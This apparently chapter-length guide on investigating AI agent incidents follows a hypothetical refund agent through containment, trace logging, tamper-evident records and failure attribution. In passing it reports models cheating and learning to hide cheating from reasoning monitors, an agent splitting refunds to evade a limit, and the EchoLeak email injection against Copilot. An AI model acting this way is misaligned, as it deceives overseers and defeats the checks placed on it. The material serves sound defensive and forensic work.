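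Over the next 24 hours, responders use software to look for related cases and extend the protection to them, because there may be thousands. At the retailer, staff find that most of Monday's refunds relied on the same old page. They search the index for other withdrawn pages and find two. They also discover that the website's chat assistant uses the same index. The assistant can't pay refunds, but it has been telling customers about the old policy.

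The third stage repairs the source and can take days or weeks. The web team finds that a routine rebuild put the old page back, and changes the publishing software to remove withdrawn pages from the index. Microsoft warns against relying permanently on lists of blocked inputs, because attackers find ways around them. The refund case has no attacker, but a block on one page's address would still fail if the next rebuild gave the page a new one.

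Microsoft also recommends a watch period after each stage, with a written condition for ending it, because one successful test does not prove a fix will hold when outputs vary. It describes the three stages as its own practice but gives no figures on how quickly they end incidents or how often the problems return.

### AIR: letting the agent respond to its own incident

In *AIR*, Xiao and colleagues tested whether an agent could detect an incident, repair the damage and prevent a repeat without waiting for people. Each AIR rule specifies a tool call that triggers it, a condition to check and a remedy. After the tool runs, the agent inspects its environment to decide whether the condition is true. If it is, the agent carries out the remedy with its own tools and then ends the original task.

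In one example, an agent doing household tasks pours coffee onto a television that is switched on. The "pour" action triggers a rule that checks for liquid on an electrical appliance. The remedy is to turn off the appliance and then clean up the spill.

The first rule limits damage that has already begun. The agent then writes a second rule, a guardrail based on the incident and meant to prevent a recurrence. AIR compares each new plan with this guardrail and blocks any matching action before it happens.

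A rule for the refund agent, in AIR's format, might be:

```
rule @refund_from_withdrawn_page
trigger issue_refund
check
the refund relied on a policy page that the retailer has withdrawn.
remediate
cancel the refund if the payment is still pending,
then send the order number and amount to staff.
end
```

The agent, like a second model used as a guardrail, would need a list of withdrawn pages from a source other than the faulty index.

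Xiao and colleagues tested three agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-5: one that writes and runs code, one that does household tasks, and one that uses a web browser. The table adds up the agents' results by category. An incident counts as prevented if the guardrail rule written afterwards stops it in a later run.

| Agent | Tasks | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Prevented in a later run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
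| Code | 750 | 567 | 542 | 122 of the 122 they considered repairable | 535 |
| Household | 250 | 143 | 143 | 134 | 138 |
| Browser | 210 | 47 | 44 | 43 | 43 |

The AIR paper reports success rates above 90 per cent for detection, repair and prevention. But for the code agent, it considers repair possible in only 7 of 25 risk categories. The other 18 account for 445 incidents, nearly four in five, including deleting files and posting private ones online. AIR acts after the tool has run, so for these incidents it can only try to prevent the next one.

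The AIR paper attributes some of the missed detections to code that did not contain the intended fault, so the number of real incidents is uncertain. In one category, the table reports 25 incidents prevented but only 19 detected, even though AIR writes a guardrail rule only after detecting an incident. The paper does not explain this discrepancy.

Written remedies seem to help. When the agents had to work out their own repairs without them, success fell from 92 to 81 per cent for the household agent and from 98 to 77 per cent for the browser agent. The second gap may be overstated, because 98 per cent matches 43 of the 44 detected incidents, while 77 per cent matches 36 of all 47 incidents.

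To test prevention over time, each agent ran the same sample of tasks three times, with the guardrail rules kept between rounds. Incidents fell from 54 to 6 to 0 for the code agent, from 67 to 5 to 2 for the household agent, and from 8 to 1 to 0 for the browser agent. Repeating the tasks tests whether the same incidents return but gives less evidence about new ones.

AIR flagged none of 85 safe tasks as incidents, although the browser agent completed only 8 of its 35 safe tasks. This result does not measure how often the new guardrail rules would block legitimate work. One example rule, written after an agent copied a password file, blocks all copying from system directories into user folders, which could also stop harmless copying.

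The checks also take time. For the household agent, detecting an incident took about 9 seconds and repairing it 22 seconds, while the task itself took 21 seconds. Safe household and browser tasks took at least 40 per cent longer with AIR running.

People wrote the rules from the test sets' descriptions of the dangers, and people graded the results. When GPT-5 wrote the rules, detection fell to 85 per cent for the code agent, 96 per cent for the household agent and 89 per cent for the browser agent. Some of GPT-5's remedies were impossible, such as restoring a deleted file. Xiao and colleagues recommend that people check and correct such rules.

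AIR also depends on the agent that caused the incident to judge and repair it. An agent that misread the situation once may do so again, and one following an attacker's planted command may not report the problem. The AIR paper suggests sending uncertain cases to people, but this requires the agent to recognise its own uncertainty. Some remedies also destroy evidence. For example, the browser agent deletes a suspicious email after opening it, though an investigator would want to read it. Saving a copy first would preserve the evidence.

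### Undoing the damage

By Tuesday morning, the retailer knows which 400 refunds were wrong. Suppose 60 are still pending and the payment provider can cancel them. Canceling them recovers $7,200. The other 340, worth $40,800, have already reached customers.

The retailer could ask those customers to return the money, but the agent told them they were entitled to it, and some will have spent it. Once its lawyers have checked what it can claim, the retailer may decide to bear the loss. It also has to write to the 60 customers whose refunds it cancelled, because their confirmation emails are now wrong. Honest customers still need about 100 refunds a day. Paying these by hand takes five minutes each, or just over eight hours of one employee's time a day.

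Customers may also need compensation for the containment itself. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer restricting its model could offer credits to individual subscribers and pay business customers for their losses. They want these costs settled before deployment, so that the expense does not discourage the developer from acting.

An action is easier to undo if the designers have planned for it. The May 2026 guidance from CISA and its partners, as quoted by the AI company TinyFish, puts "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". If the refund tool had held every payment until the next morning, the retailer could have cancelled all 400, though its customers would have waited one more night for their money.

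### Rebuilding and restarting

Staff build a new index from a list of current pages that the policy manager has approved, rather than restore last week's backup, which contains the two other withdrawn pages they found on Tuesday. They also compare the prompt and tool settings with the approved versions and replace the agent's credentials.

Next, engineers test the repair on a copy of the system, with a dummy payment tool so that no money moves. They first replay Monday's requests with the old index to confirm that the copy reproduces the fault. If the copy refuses the refunds even with the old index, a refusal with the new one isn't evidence that the repair worked. They then repeat the requests with the new index, enough times to account for variation in the model's outputs, and try different wording and products. They also run valid requests, because an agent that refuses every refund would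 pass the other tests.

The retailer's new $1,000 hourly limit needs its own test, so an engineer puts the old page back into the test index and checks that the limit holds the ninth refund. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that operators should also confirm that monitors, logs, shutdown mechanisms and limits on outgoing network connections work before restarting an agent. Under the October practices, operators should test the procedure for returning to service in advance, so that nobody has to invent it during an incident.

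Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat restores the original conditions. At the retailer, this would mean turning the refund tool back on while the publishing software could still put old pages into the index. If the repair isn't finished, the agent can return to use, but without permission to issue refunds.

After the repair, the agent returns to use in steps. For the first three days, it proposes refunds and staff approve each one. For the next two weeks, it pays refunds of up to $50 by itself, while staff review a sample every day. The $200 limit returns only if the sample contains no refund based on a withdrawn page. If staff find such a refund, the supervisor pauses the tool again.

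Before the first step, the manager responsible for the agent signs a short record of the decision, which lists the tests, the version of each part and the remaining risk. A different faulty page could still cause one wrong refund an hour without reaching the hourly limit. That would cost $1,200 in a ten-hour day, or $8,400 if nobody noticed until a weekly review. The manager can accept that possible loss, or keep staff approval in place until someone builds a check that catches wrong refunds sooner.

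## What must a trace record to serve as evidence?

The retailer's staff could connect Monday's refunds to an old policy page because the harness had saved what the agent read before each payment. Many systems do not save this, and a widely used open standard leaves it out by default.

### How a trace links the steps of a task

A trace is the linked record of everything that happened during one task. It consists of spans, each recording one timed step, such as a model call, a search or a payment.

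When a customer's message arrives, the harness generates a random trace identifier and attaches it to every span of that task. Each span also has its own identifier and that of its parent, the step that started it. Software can use these identifiers to arrange the spans into a tree even if they arrive out of order from different machines.

The refund tool runs on a different server from the harness, so the harness must add the trace identifier and its current span identifier to the request. The refund service labels its own spans with the same trace identifier and records the harness's span as their parent. A web standard, W3C Trace Context, sets the format for passing these identifiers. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article for the software vendor TrueFoundry, describes conventions for passing this information through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting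 agents to tools. An agent that hands part of its work to another agent must also pass on the identifiers.

If any program fails to pass on the trace identifiers, the next service starts a new trace, and an investigator has to match the two halves by time. An outside payment provider may also not share its spans, so the harness should save the payment number, which appears in both companies' records. When an agent writes and runs its own script, the trace has one span for the script and none for the network requests it makes, unless other software records those.

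A trace identifier also doesn't prove who did something, because any program that receives one can write spans under it.

### What the OpenTelemetry conventions ask for

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for traces. Its conventions for generative AI give fields standard names, so one vendor's software can read another's records. The conventions are still in development. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and Wang found no official release there as of 21 August.

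According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.37 replaced the separate event for each message with three fields for the instructions, inputs and outputs. Software written for older versions should keep its old format by default, so investigators may find the same kind of message stored in different places in two of the retailer's systems.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, in an edition from before the move, has several requirement levels. The table lists the main fields.

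| Step | Required, some only when available | Recommended | Only if the deployer opts in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model call | Operation, provider, requested model, conversation identifier, random seed | Model that answered, response identifier, temperature, token counts | System instructions, input messages, output messages, tool definitions |
| Retrieval | Operation, data source | Server address | Search query, list of documents |
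| Tool call | Operation | Tool name, call identifier | Arguments, result |

Software that follows the conventions therefore does not record message content by default. A default trace of a wrong refund would show that the agent searched the policy index and ran the refund tool, but would omit the page the agent found, the order number and the amount.

OpenTelemetry chose this default because messages are often large and sensitive, storing them costs money, and the people who maintain a system may have no right to read its users' conversations. A deployer can opt in and put the content on the spans, or store it separately and put a pointer on each span. The conventions recommend separate storage for live systems with heavy traffic or sensitive data, but this edition did not yet define a common form for the pointer.

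Even if the retailer opts in to every field, it still has to add the text of retrieved documents, the index version and guardrail decisions itself. Under the conventions, each document in a retrieval span should have at least an identifier and a relevance score, but need not include its text. The retrieval fields don't include the index version, and the fields for these three kinds of step don't include a guardrail's decision.

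Both model fields matter because a vendor may redirect a general model name to a newer version. The retailer would keep requesting the same name, and only the name of the model that answered would show the change.

### One wrongful refund, span by span

At 2:14 p.m. on Monday, a customer asks for her money back on a $120 jacket that arrived 75 days ago. The current policy allows refunds for 30 days, and the old page allowed them for 90. In the trace below, identifiers are shortened and the fields that show the cause are in bold.

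| Span | Parent | Step | Recorded details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | None | Refund agent starts | Conversation 8812, prompt version 31 |
| 02 | 01 | Model call | Requests the record for order 7731 |
| 03 | 01 | Order lookup | $120, delivered 75 days ago |
| 04 | 01 | Model call | Requests a search for "refund deadline" |
| 05 | 01 | Retrieval | Page "returns-policy", score 0.91, **index version 48**, **text: "refunds within 90 days of delivery"** |
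| 06 | 01 | Model call | Requests a $120 refund on order 7731 |
| 07 | 01 | Guardrail | $120 is below the $200 limit: allow |
| 08 | 01 | Refund tool | Paid, payment number 60417 |
| 09 | 08 | Payment service, on another server | $120 sent to the customer's card |
| 10 | 01 | Model call | Writes a confirmation email |
| 11 | 01 | Email tool | Sent |

Without the fields in bold, only the payment in the trace would look wrong. Both versions of the page are named "returns-policy", so an investigator would think the agent had looked up the right page and then broken its 30-day rule, and would probably suspect the model.

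The retrieved text shows that the model was not at fault, since 75 days is within 90. The index version shows where the text came from. Version 47 contains the 30-day page, but version 48, which the website's software built on Monday morning, contains the old page. The investigator can now ask the web team about that rebuild.

If the retailer keeps every version of the index, each trace can record the version number and the passage's identifier instead of a copy of the page, since those are enough to look up the text. If each rebuild overwrites the last, the trace has to include the text because no other copy will survive.

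### Evidence outside the trace

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors, such as training, the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) and the harness code, stay the same from one use to the next. Contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and the information the agent received, vary by case. Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent handled that information, such as overlooking an order date, though the paper does not claim that agents think as people do.

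Span 05 contains the old page, which is a contextual factor. A system factor is harder to find in one trace because it is present in every trace. Ezell and colleagues cite xAI's chatbot Grok, which in May 2025 brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations after a change to its system prompt. An investigator needs the earlier prompts and the date of each change to find such a cause.

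The effects of changes to a model can be even harder to separate. OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company later said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to keep a change log for each model version that covers its data, feedback, training methods and surrounding code.

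The security outlet SC Media proposes six evidence objects for agent incidents. Most have a counterpart in the 2025 framework.

| SC Media | Ezell and colleagues | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and context | System prompts, user prompts, external information | Prompt version 31, the customer's message, the policy text |
| Tools and capabilities | Tool versions, possible actions, access requirements | The refund tool and what its payment account may do |
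| Action log with decision trace | Model actions, harness logs, reasoning text | The spans above and any refused requests |
| Authority and delegation | How the agent gained access to a tool | Who gave the agent its payment credential |
| Outputs and downstream effects | The tool's state before, during and after use | The payment ledger, emails and stock records |
| Configuration snapshot | Model version, temperature, random seeds | The same, plus the index version |

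When agents delegate tasks, SC Media advises investigators to start with the credential of the agent that acted and work back through any other agents to the person who first authorised the task. It suggests that companies test whether they can do this within two minutes for any credential in use. If the retailer's help-desk agent had asked the refund agent to pay, a team that stopped at the refund agent might restrict the wrong account.

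Ezell and colleagues call for more information about how the model was developed. They also recommend that developers give investigators secure access to the same model version after severe incidents to help them reconstruct the event. The retailer can collect most of the six objects from its own systems, but only the developer can supply the training history.

Refused actions belong in the log because they can change how an investigator interprets the allowed ones. Two refunds of $175 on one order might be for two pairs of shoes. If the guardrail refused a $350 refund on that order four seconds earlier, the agent was probably splitting the refund to get around the limit.

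Investigators also need to check the trace against other systems. "Paid" in span 08 is only the refund tool's report, and they have to confirm it in the payment ledger. A refund may also trigger changes the agent never requested, such as adding a jacket back to the stock count while the customer still has it.

The EchoLeak vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows why investigators need internal records. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's own or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. They say an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning text and the history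 of Copilot's defences to find the cause and judge the fix.

### Detecting an altered record

A log is weak evidence if the agent or an employee could have changed it. The harness should send each entry straight to storage that the agent has no credential for, and that storage should allow new entries but block changes and deletions. An administrator may still be able to alter the log, so the retailer also needs a way to detect tampering.

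One method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and with a good function even a small edit gives a different one. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous entry's fingerprint.

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. This example uses a much weaker rule that a reader can check by hand. The rule multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the refund in dollars, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder.

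| Entry | Refund | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120 | 31 × 0 + 120 = 120 | 120 |
| 2 | $180 | 31 × 120 + 180 = 3,900 | 909 |
| 3 | $90 | 31 × 909 + 90 = 28,269 | 353 |

Suppose somebody changes entry 2 from $180 to $80. An auditor who recalculates its fingerprint gets 809, but the log contains 909. If the forger also replaces 909 with 809, entry 3's fingerprint should now be 244, but the log still contains 353.

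A forger who can rewrite the whole log can change that number too, and the chain will look intact. The auditor can detect this only with a copy of the original final fingerprint, 353, from somewhere the forger couldn't reach. A trusted timestamping service can provide one. The retailer sends the service the latest fingerprint, and the service adds the time and signs both. The signature proves that the fingerprint existed by that time, and if anyone later changes the entries behind it, they will no longer match it. If the retailer sends a fingerprint once an hour, somebody with full access to the log still has up to an hour to rewrite the newest entries unnoticed.

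The chain cannot show that an entry was true. If the harness writes $80 for a $180 refund, the chain protects the wrong amount. It also cannot show that the harness recorded every event. OpenTelemetry (2026) warns on its blog that an empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that a system stopped reporting. Because the harness does not write the payment ledger, the retailer can check for missing traces by comparing counts. If the ledger has 500 refunds for Monday and the trace store has 430, 70 traces are missing.

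### What sampling and deletion remove

The trace of one long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of which have nothing to do with a given failure, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026). Saving the full input of every call can multiply this figure, because the harness usually sends the model the whole history again each time. If an agent makes 40 calls and each adds 2,500 tokens, the final history has 100,000 tokens, but the saved inputs total about 2 million. Saving each message once and referring to it in later records avoids the repetition.

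Many companies save money by sampling, or keeping only some traces. If the retailer keeps a random 1 per cent, it can expect to have four traces from the 400 wrong refunds, with about a 2 per cent chance of having none. Four might be enough to find the old page. But if the agent splits a $350 refund only once, there is a 99 per cent chance that the retailer will have discarded the trace.

Software that samples traces at the start of a task may discard one that later contains a payment, an error or a refusal. It is safer to decide after the task ends and keep every such trace. OpenTelemetry also allows software to upload message content separately, and this upload should run even when the sampler discards the trace.

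Evidence is also lost when records are deleted at the end of a retention period. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. If the refund fault causes ten wrong refunds a day for 40 days, 30-day retention will have deleted the records of the first 100 by the end, including those from the day the fault began.

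Some developers also offer to keep no data by default for approved customers. Ezell and colleagues accept that this may make a full investigation impossible. They suggest strict eligibility rules, which could at least reduce misuse.

### How far to trust recorded reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Ezell and colleagues count this text as evidence for all three of their groups of causes. They cite OpenAI models that wrote about cheating on a task before cheating, but they also cite research showing that such text does not always match the process that produced the answer.

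SC Media advises companies not to build their evidence plans around the model's reasoning, because most AI products in use do not expose it. Some products provide a summary, but nobody has verified that the summary matches the computation. SC Media instead recommends recording a "decision trace" of what the agent had available at each step, what it chose, and what came back. The same article later recommends logging why the agent made each decision, which a decision trace cannot fully show.

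The decision trace is better evidence than reasoning text, but reasoning text can still help an investigator decide where to look. If the refund agent writes "the policy allows 90 days", the investigator can find those words in span 05. But if it writes "this customer seems honest", no other record can confirm that this impression affected the refund. To find out, the investigator would have to rerun the task more than once without that detail, because the output varies.

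The developer's training methods also affect how reliable the model's written reasoning is as evidence. Ezell and colleagues describe a finding that penalising a model for writing about cheating can teach it to hide the cheating. An investigator who finds nothing suspicious in the reasoning should therefore ask whether the developer trained on that text. The answer would be in the developer's change log, which the retailer probably cannot see.

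### Joining the vendor's records to the customer's

The developer may hold reasoning text and filter scores that the retailer never sees. The response identifier, a recommended field in the OpenTelemetry conventions, can link them to the retailer's records. The retailer can use it to request the records of one model call, instead of requesting everything from around 2:14 p.m. on Monday and relying on the two companies' clocks, which may disagree.

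Users may also have evidence. Ezell and colleagues note that when an agent works in a user's own browser, only the user may know which accounts the agent could reach and which settings were on. Screenshots from one session may also not show that the user or the agent accepted a data-sharing policy in an earlier one. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask users to volunteer this information, as ordinary software does after a crash.

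### Full logging or privacy

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers store complete inputs and outputs by default, with timestamps and anonymised user identifiers. Nobody knows before an incident which details will matter. If a fraudster tricks the refund agent with a command planted in a customer's message, that message is the main evidence, and a log of amounts and page names will not contain it.

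The argument against storing conversations is that most never become evidence, and storing them puts customers' addresses and medical details at risk of theft and of snooping by employees. EU data protection law also requires companies to keep only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and to delete it when that need ends.

The retailer in the refund case could sort its records by sensitivity. The index version and policy text, which revealed the cause, contain no customer information, so the retailer can keep them for years, along with the prompt versions and guardrail decisions. It can put customers' messages in a separate store that only a few people may open, delete them after 90 days, and suspend deletion when an incident begins. Ezell and colleagues propose a similar default period that a company can extend, with longer storage where incidents are more likely or more severe,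 such as when agents help with financial decisions. Some evidence will still be deleted before a late complaint arrives, but most customers would probably prefer that risk to permanent storage of their messages.

Deletion can also conflict with the hash chain. If a log entry contains a customer's message and she has it erased, the entry no longer matches its fingerprint. The harness can avoid this by storing the message elsewhere and putting only a fingerprint of it in the log. It should add a long random number to the message before calculating that fingerprint. Otherwise, somebody could guess a short text, such as an address, and check the guess against the log. When the retailer deletes the message and the random number, the log entry still matches its fingerprint.

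## How is the cause of a failure found from a trace?

The trace of the jacket refund has eleven spans. An investigator who knows that the $120 payment was wrong still has to determine which span caused the error. Engineers call this failure attribution, which means identifying the component and step that caused a failure. A person can do it by hand for eleven spans, but some agents take hundreds of steps per task, so researchers are trying to automate it.

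### The decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined the problem precisely for multi-agent systems. On their benchmark, Who&When, software has to name the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on AgentOps*, write the test as a formula. Let σ be the recorded run, and let f(σ) be 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. Let g(σ, i) be the same run with step i corrected. Step i is then at fault if

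f(σ) = 0 and f(g(σ, i)) = 1

and the decisive step is the smallest i for which this holds. Several spans of the jacket trace pass the test.

| Span | Correction | What would have followed | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 05, retrieval | Return the current 30-day page | The model refuses, because 75 days is too late | Yes |
| 06, model call | Refuse the refund | No payment | Yes |
| 07, guardrail | Refuse the call | No payment | Yes |
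| 10, model call | Write a different email | The money has already gone | No |

The decisive step is span 05, since the order lookup and the search before it contain nothing to correct.

The answer depends on what counts as an error. If the retailer thinks its prompt should have told the agent to check the date of every policy page, the fault was there from span 01. Wang, Li and their co-authors find the definition too narrow, partly because an agent's results depend heavily on prompts written before the run. They also point out that a run can finish its task and still contain an error.

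The definition also fails when either of two errors would have been enough to cause the failure. Suppose the order record had wrongly shown delivery 20 days ago instead of 75. The agent would still have paid with the correct policy page, because 20 days is within its 30-day limit, and with the correct date, because 75 days is within the wrong page's 90-day limit. The trace therefore has no single step whose correction would have prevented the payment, so it has no decisive step despite containing two errors.

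### Why the visible error often comes later

An accountant looking at the jacket refund would first notice the payment in span 08. An engineer reading the trace might stop at span 06, where the model requested the refund. The request and the payment both came after the decisive step and were reasonable given what span 05 returned.

*TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) describes an invented case in which a finance assistant checks a $45,000 consulting invoice. The assistant opens a written procedure that sends invoices under $50,000 through ordinary approval. The company had lowered that limit to $25,000 some months before, but nobody had updated the procedure. The assistant then retrieves a vendor record with a flag for procurement review, and a purchase order whose procurement approval is still pending. The procedure doesn't mention either field, so the assistant ignores both and approves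 the ordinary route. All five tool calls succeed, and nobody notices a problem until an internal audit.

The diagnosing model in the example gives the outdated procedure a score of 0.85 and no other step more than 0.15. An investigator could easily have blamed the ignored flags, which look like carelessness, and looked no further. The seven scores are best read as a ranking, because they add up to 1.25 although the dataset's design rules require attribution scores to sum to 1.

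The decisive step is not always the best place for a repair. Somebody has to update the procedure, but a rule that stops any payment with a pending approval would also have prevented this failure and would catch other outdated procedures.

### Letting a language model read the trace

The simplest method is to give a language model the whole trace and ask which step caused the failure. This takes one model call, but the trace may be very long, and the model has to separate the cause from its effects.

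The model can instead go through the trace step by step. It receives the first step and judges whether it is wrong, then receives the first two and judges the second, and so on until it finds an error. Each judgement is easier, but making more of them gives the model more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose the model wrongly flags 3 per cent of correct steps and the real error is at step 30. The chance that it reaches step 30 without a false alarm is 0.97²⁹, or 41 per cent.

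Binary search takes fewer model calls than checking each step in turn. A model is used to pick the half of the trace that contains the error, and the process repeats on that half until one step remains. A 40-step trace takes up to six answers. If each answer is independently right 90 per cent of the time, all six are right only 53 per cent of the time. After an early mistake, the search stays in the wrong half and cannot find the error.

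Early results were poor. Who&When contains hand-labelled failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method in 2025 identified the responsible agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the decisive step in 14.2 per cent, and some methods did worse than random guessing. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 148 other hand-labelled traces, and the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11 per cent.

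*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the Who&When test with newer models. It reports separate results for 126 traces from algorithm-designed systems and 58 from human-designed systems. Reading step by step, DeepSeek-V3.2 found the exact step in 36.5 per cent of the traces from algorithm-designed systems when it was also given the correct answer to the agents' task. GPT-5.1 found it in 24.1 per cent of the traces from human-designed systems without being given the answer.

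A stronger model doesn't always diagnose better. On a dataset that Bi and colleagues built, GPT-4o found 8.9 per cent of the faults when reading traces step by step, and the newer GPT-5.1 found only 1.3 per cent. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better, but the result is a reason to test them before relying on them.

None of these reading methods would work well on the jacket trace. The policy page allows 90 days, the jacket arrived 75 days ago, and the agent paid. A model with only the trace can't detect the error, because finding it requires comparing the trace with the current policy. TRACE gets this kind of outside information from the user's complaint, which it turns into a statement of what the user expected and what the agent did. It then presents the trace in reverse order, so that the model works back from the answer to the earliest step that conflicts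 with the complaint. In cases like the jacket, TRACE would rarely have a complaint to use, because customers who wrongly receive $120 rarely report it.

### Checking each step against constraints

Another approach is to write down what a correct run must satisfy before looking for errors. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes software that generates such constraints, checks them at every step, and logs each violation with the evidence for it. A language model then uses this log to pick the critical step and the type of failure.

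For the refund agent, the constraints might be:

- the agent looks up the order before it requests a refund;
- every policy passage it retrieves matches the current approved page;
- the time since delivery is within the limit in that passage.

The jacket refund satisfies the first and third constraints. Span 05 breaks the second, and the log would show "90 days" beside the approved "30 days". An investigator can check that entry in a minute, more easily than a model's general opinion of a long trace.

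The method depends on having the right constraint. Software that generated constraints only from the refund tool's description would probably produce only the order lookup and the $200 limit. The jacket refund satisfies both, so someone at the retailer has to supply the approved page.

Barke and colleagues tested the system on 170 failed runs from 11 kinds of task, including incident management and web browsing. On average, it was 75 per cent better than earlier methods at locating the critical step. This figure is presumably relative, so a rise from 20 to 35 per cent would be a 75 per cent improvement.

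### Following the dependencies between steps

A step can cause a later error only if something passes from one to the other. A graph of these dependencies lets an investigator start at the harm and work backwards, leaving out steps that had no part in it.

The parent links in an ordinary trace are not enough to find the cause of a failure. In the jacket trace, the agent's main span started nearly every other span, so the tree shows that spans 05 and 06 belong to the same task, but not whether the model used the passage from span 05 when it requested the refund in span 06.

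AgentScope, a system built by Bi and colleagues, uses a language model to fill in the purpose of each step, the information it used and the steps it depended on. Separate checks then look for ten types of failure, such as using irrelevant or invalid information, repeating steps, or taking an action that doesn't match the reasoning before it. AgentScope keeps every suspected failure with its evidence until the end, when a model picks the one that best explains the bad outcome. Analyzing each trace took between 25 seconds and about 12 minutes.

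On Who&When, AgentScope's best results were 38.1 per cent (48 traces) for the algorithm-designed systems and 25.9 per cent (15 traces) for the others. The best results from step-by-step reading were 46 and 14 traces, so the differences could be due to chance.

AgentScope's advantage was much larger on the researchers' own dataset, AgentErrata, where it found the exact step in up to 35 per cent of traces, compared with 17.8 per cent for step-by-step reading and 3.3 per cent for reading everything at once. The researchers made the dataset's 303 traces by inserting faults into successful runs to make the task fail. They chose these faults from the same list of ten types that AgentScope checks for, which probably helped it.

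*AgentTriage* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds the graph without a language model. It links two events only if the agent's software recorded a link between them. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent called Goose to write to a protected file. The records show the request, the agent's plan, the attempt to write and the result. The attempt and the result share a call number, so AgentTriage can match them and confirm that this attempt succeeded. It follows the links back to the request and compares the action with a policy that the researchers fixed before the run. It then reports that a forbidden write took place, and that checks on the agent's actions and on the user's request should have stopped it. It lists the events that support each claim. If the record of the result were missing, it would report only an attempted write. When a trace lacks evidence that the diagnosis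 requires, AgentTriage reports that the evidence is insufficient.

AgentTriage got every required part of the diagnosis and its evidence right in 85.8 per cent of 120 cases from five kinds of agent software. A language model given the same records and output format did so in 68.3 per cent. AgentTriage's median diagnosis took between 6 and 12 milliseconds, depending on the agent software.

AgentTriage would not explain the jacket refund, because the agent was allowed to pay $120. It also diagnoses the last completed action that affects the outside world, which in this trace would apparently be the confirmation email. It is better suited to diagnosing actions that an agent's permissions forbid.

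Ying and colleagues call their diagnoses "replayable" because anyone with the same records, policy and software version can recompute the same diagnosis. They do not rerun the agent to test whether a change would have prevented the failure.

### From a diagnosis to a repair

TRACE names the step that caused the failure and recommends a change to the prompt, procedure, tool description or knowledge base. A second model checks the diagnosis against the files that the agent used. This can reveal a missing or outdated policy, which the trace alone may not show. For faults in the knowledge base, the model chose correctly between creating and updating a document 83 per cent of the time when it could read the files, and 33 per cent when it could not.

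Zhao, Misra and Pandey tested TRACE on 60 artificial traces, each with a known fault and a dissatisfied user. They report that it identified the right step in 72.7 per cent of the traces and ranked it among the top three in 85 per cent. The 72.7 per cent can't come from scoring 60 traces once each, since 43 correct answers would give 71.7 per cent and 44 would give 73.3. In a separate comparison on ten complex traces, the method found the right step in four.

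They also report 82 per cent "fix effectiveness". A fix counts as effective if the model picks the right operation, such as updating a document, and the right file. Nobody applied the fixes and ran the agents again, so the figure does not show that the fixes would have prevented 82 per cent of the failures. The figure can be higher than the score for naming the step because the second model sometimes finds the right file after a wrong diagnosis.

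A test that did run the agents again produced a much lower figure. *Debugging the Debuggers* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PROBE, a system that diagnoses failed runs by agents doing software engineering and related office work, then gives the agent guidance for another attempt. PROBE correctly diagnosed 168 of 257 failed runs (65 per cent), but the agent succeeded on the next attempt in only 56 (22 per cent). Even if PROBE correctly finds that an agent stopped before checking its work, the agent may still be unable to do the work.

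Some of the 56 might also have succeeded on a second attempt without good guidance. The best competing method recovered 24 runs, even though its diagnoses were right much less often.

### Why the scores cannot be ranked

These tests measure different things, so a higher percentage does not mean a better tool.

| Test | Where the failures came from | What counts as correct | Best result above |
|---|---|---|---|
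| Who&When, tested in 2026 | Runs of 127 multi-agent systems | The exact step that people labelled | 38.1% and 25.9% for its two groups |
| AgentErrata | Successful runs with inserted faults | The exact step with the inserted fault | 35% |
| AgentTriage | Staged attacks and harmless tasks | A complete security diagnosis with its evidence | 85.8% |
| TRACE | Artificial traces | The exact step | 72.7% |
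| TRACE, fixes | The same traces | The right operation and the right file | 82% |
| PROBE | Failed runs on three benchmarks | The right cause | 65% |

Trace length alone can produce large differences in accuracy. A random guess is right 10 per cent of the time on a ten-step trace and 1 per cent on a hundred-step trace. Some tests also accept near misses. When Bi and colleagues count any answer within three steps of the labelled step as correct, AgentScope's best score on the algorithm-designed systems rises to 77.8 per cent. But this tolerance can cover seven steps of a ten-step trace, and GPT-5.1, reading the whole trace once, scores 79.4 per cent under the same rule.

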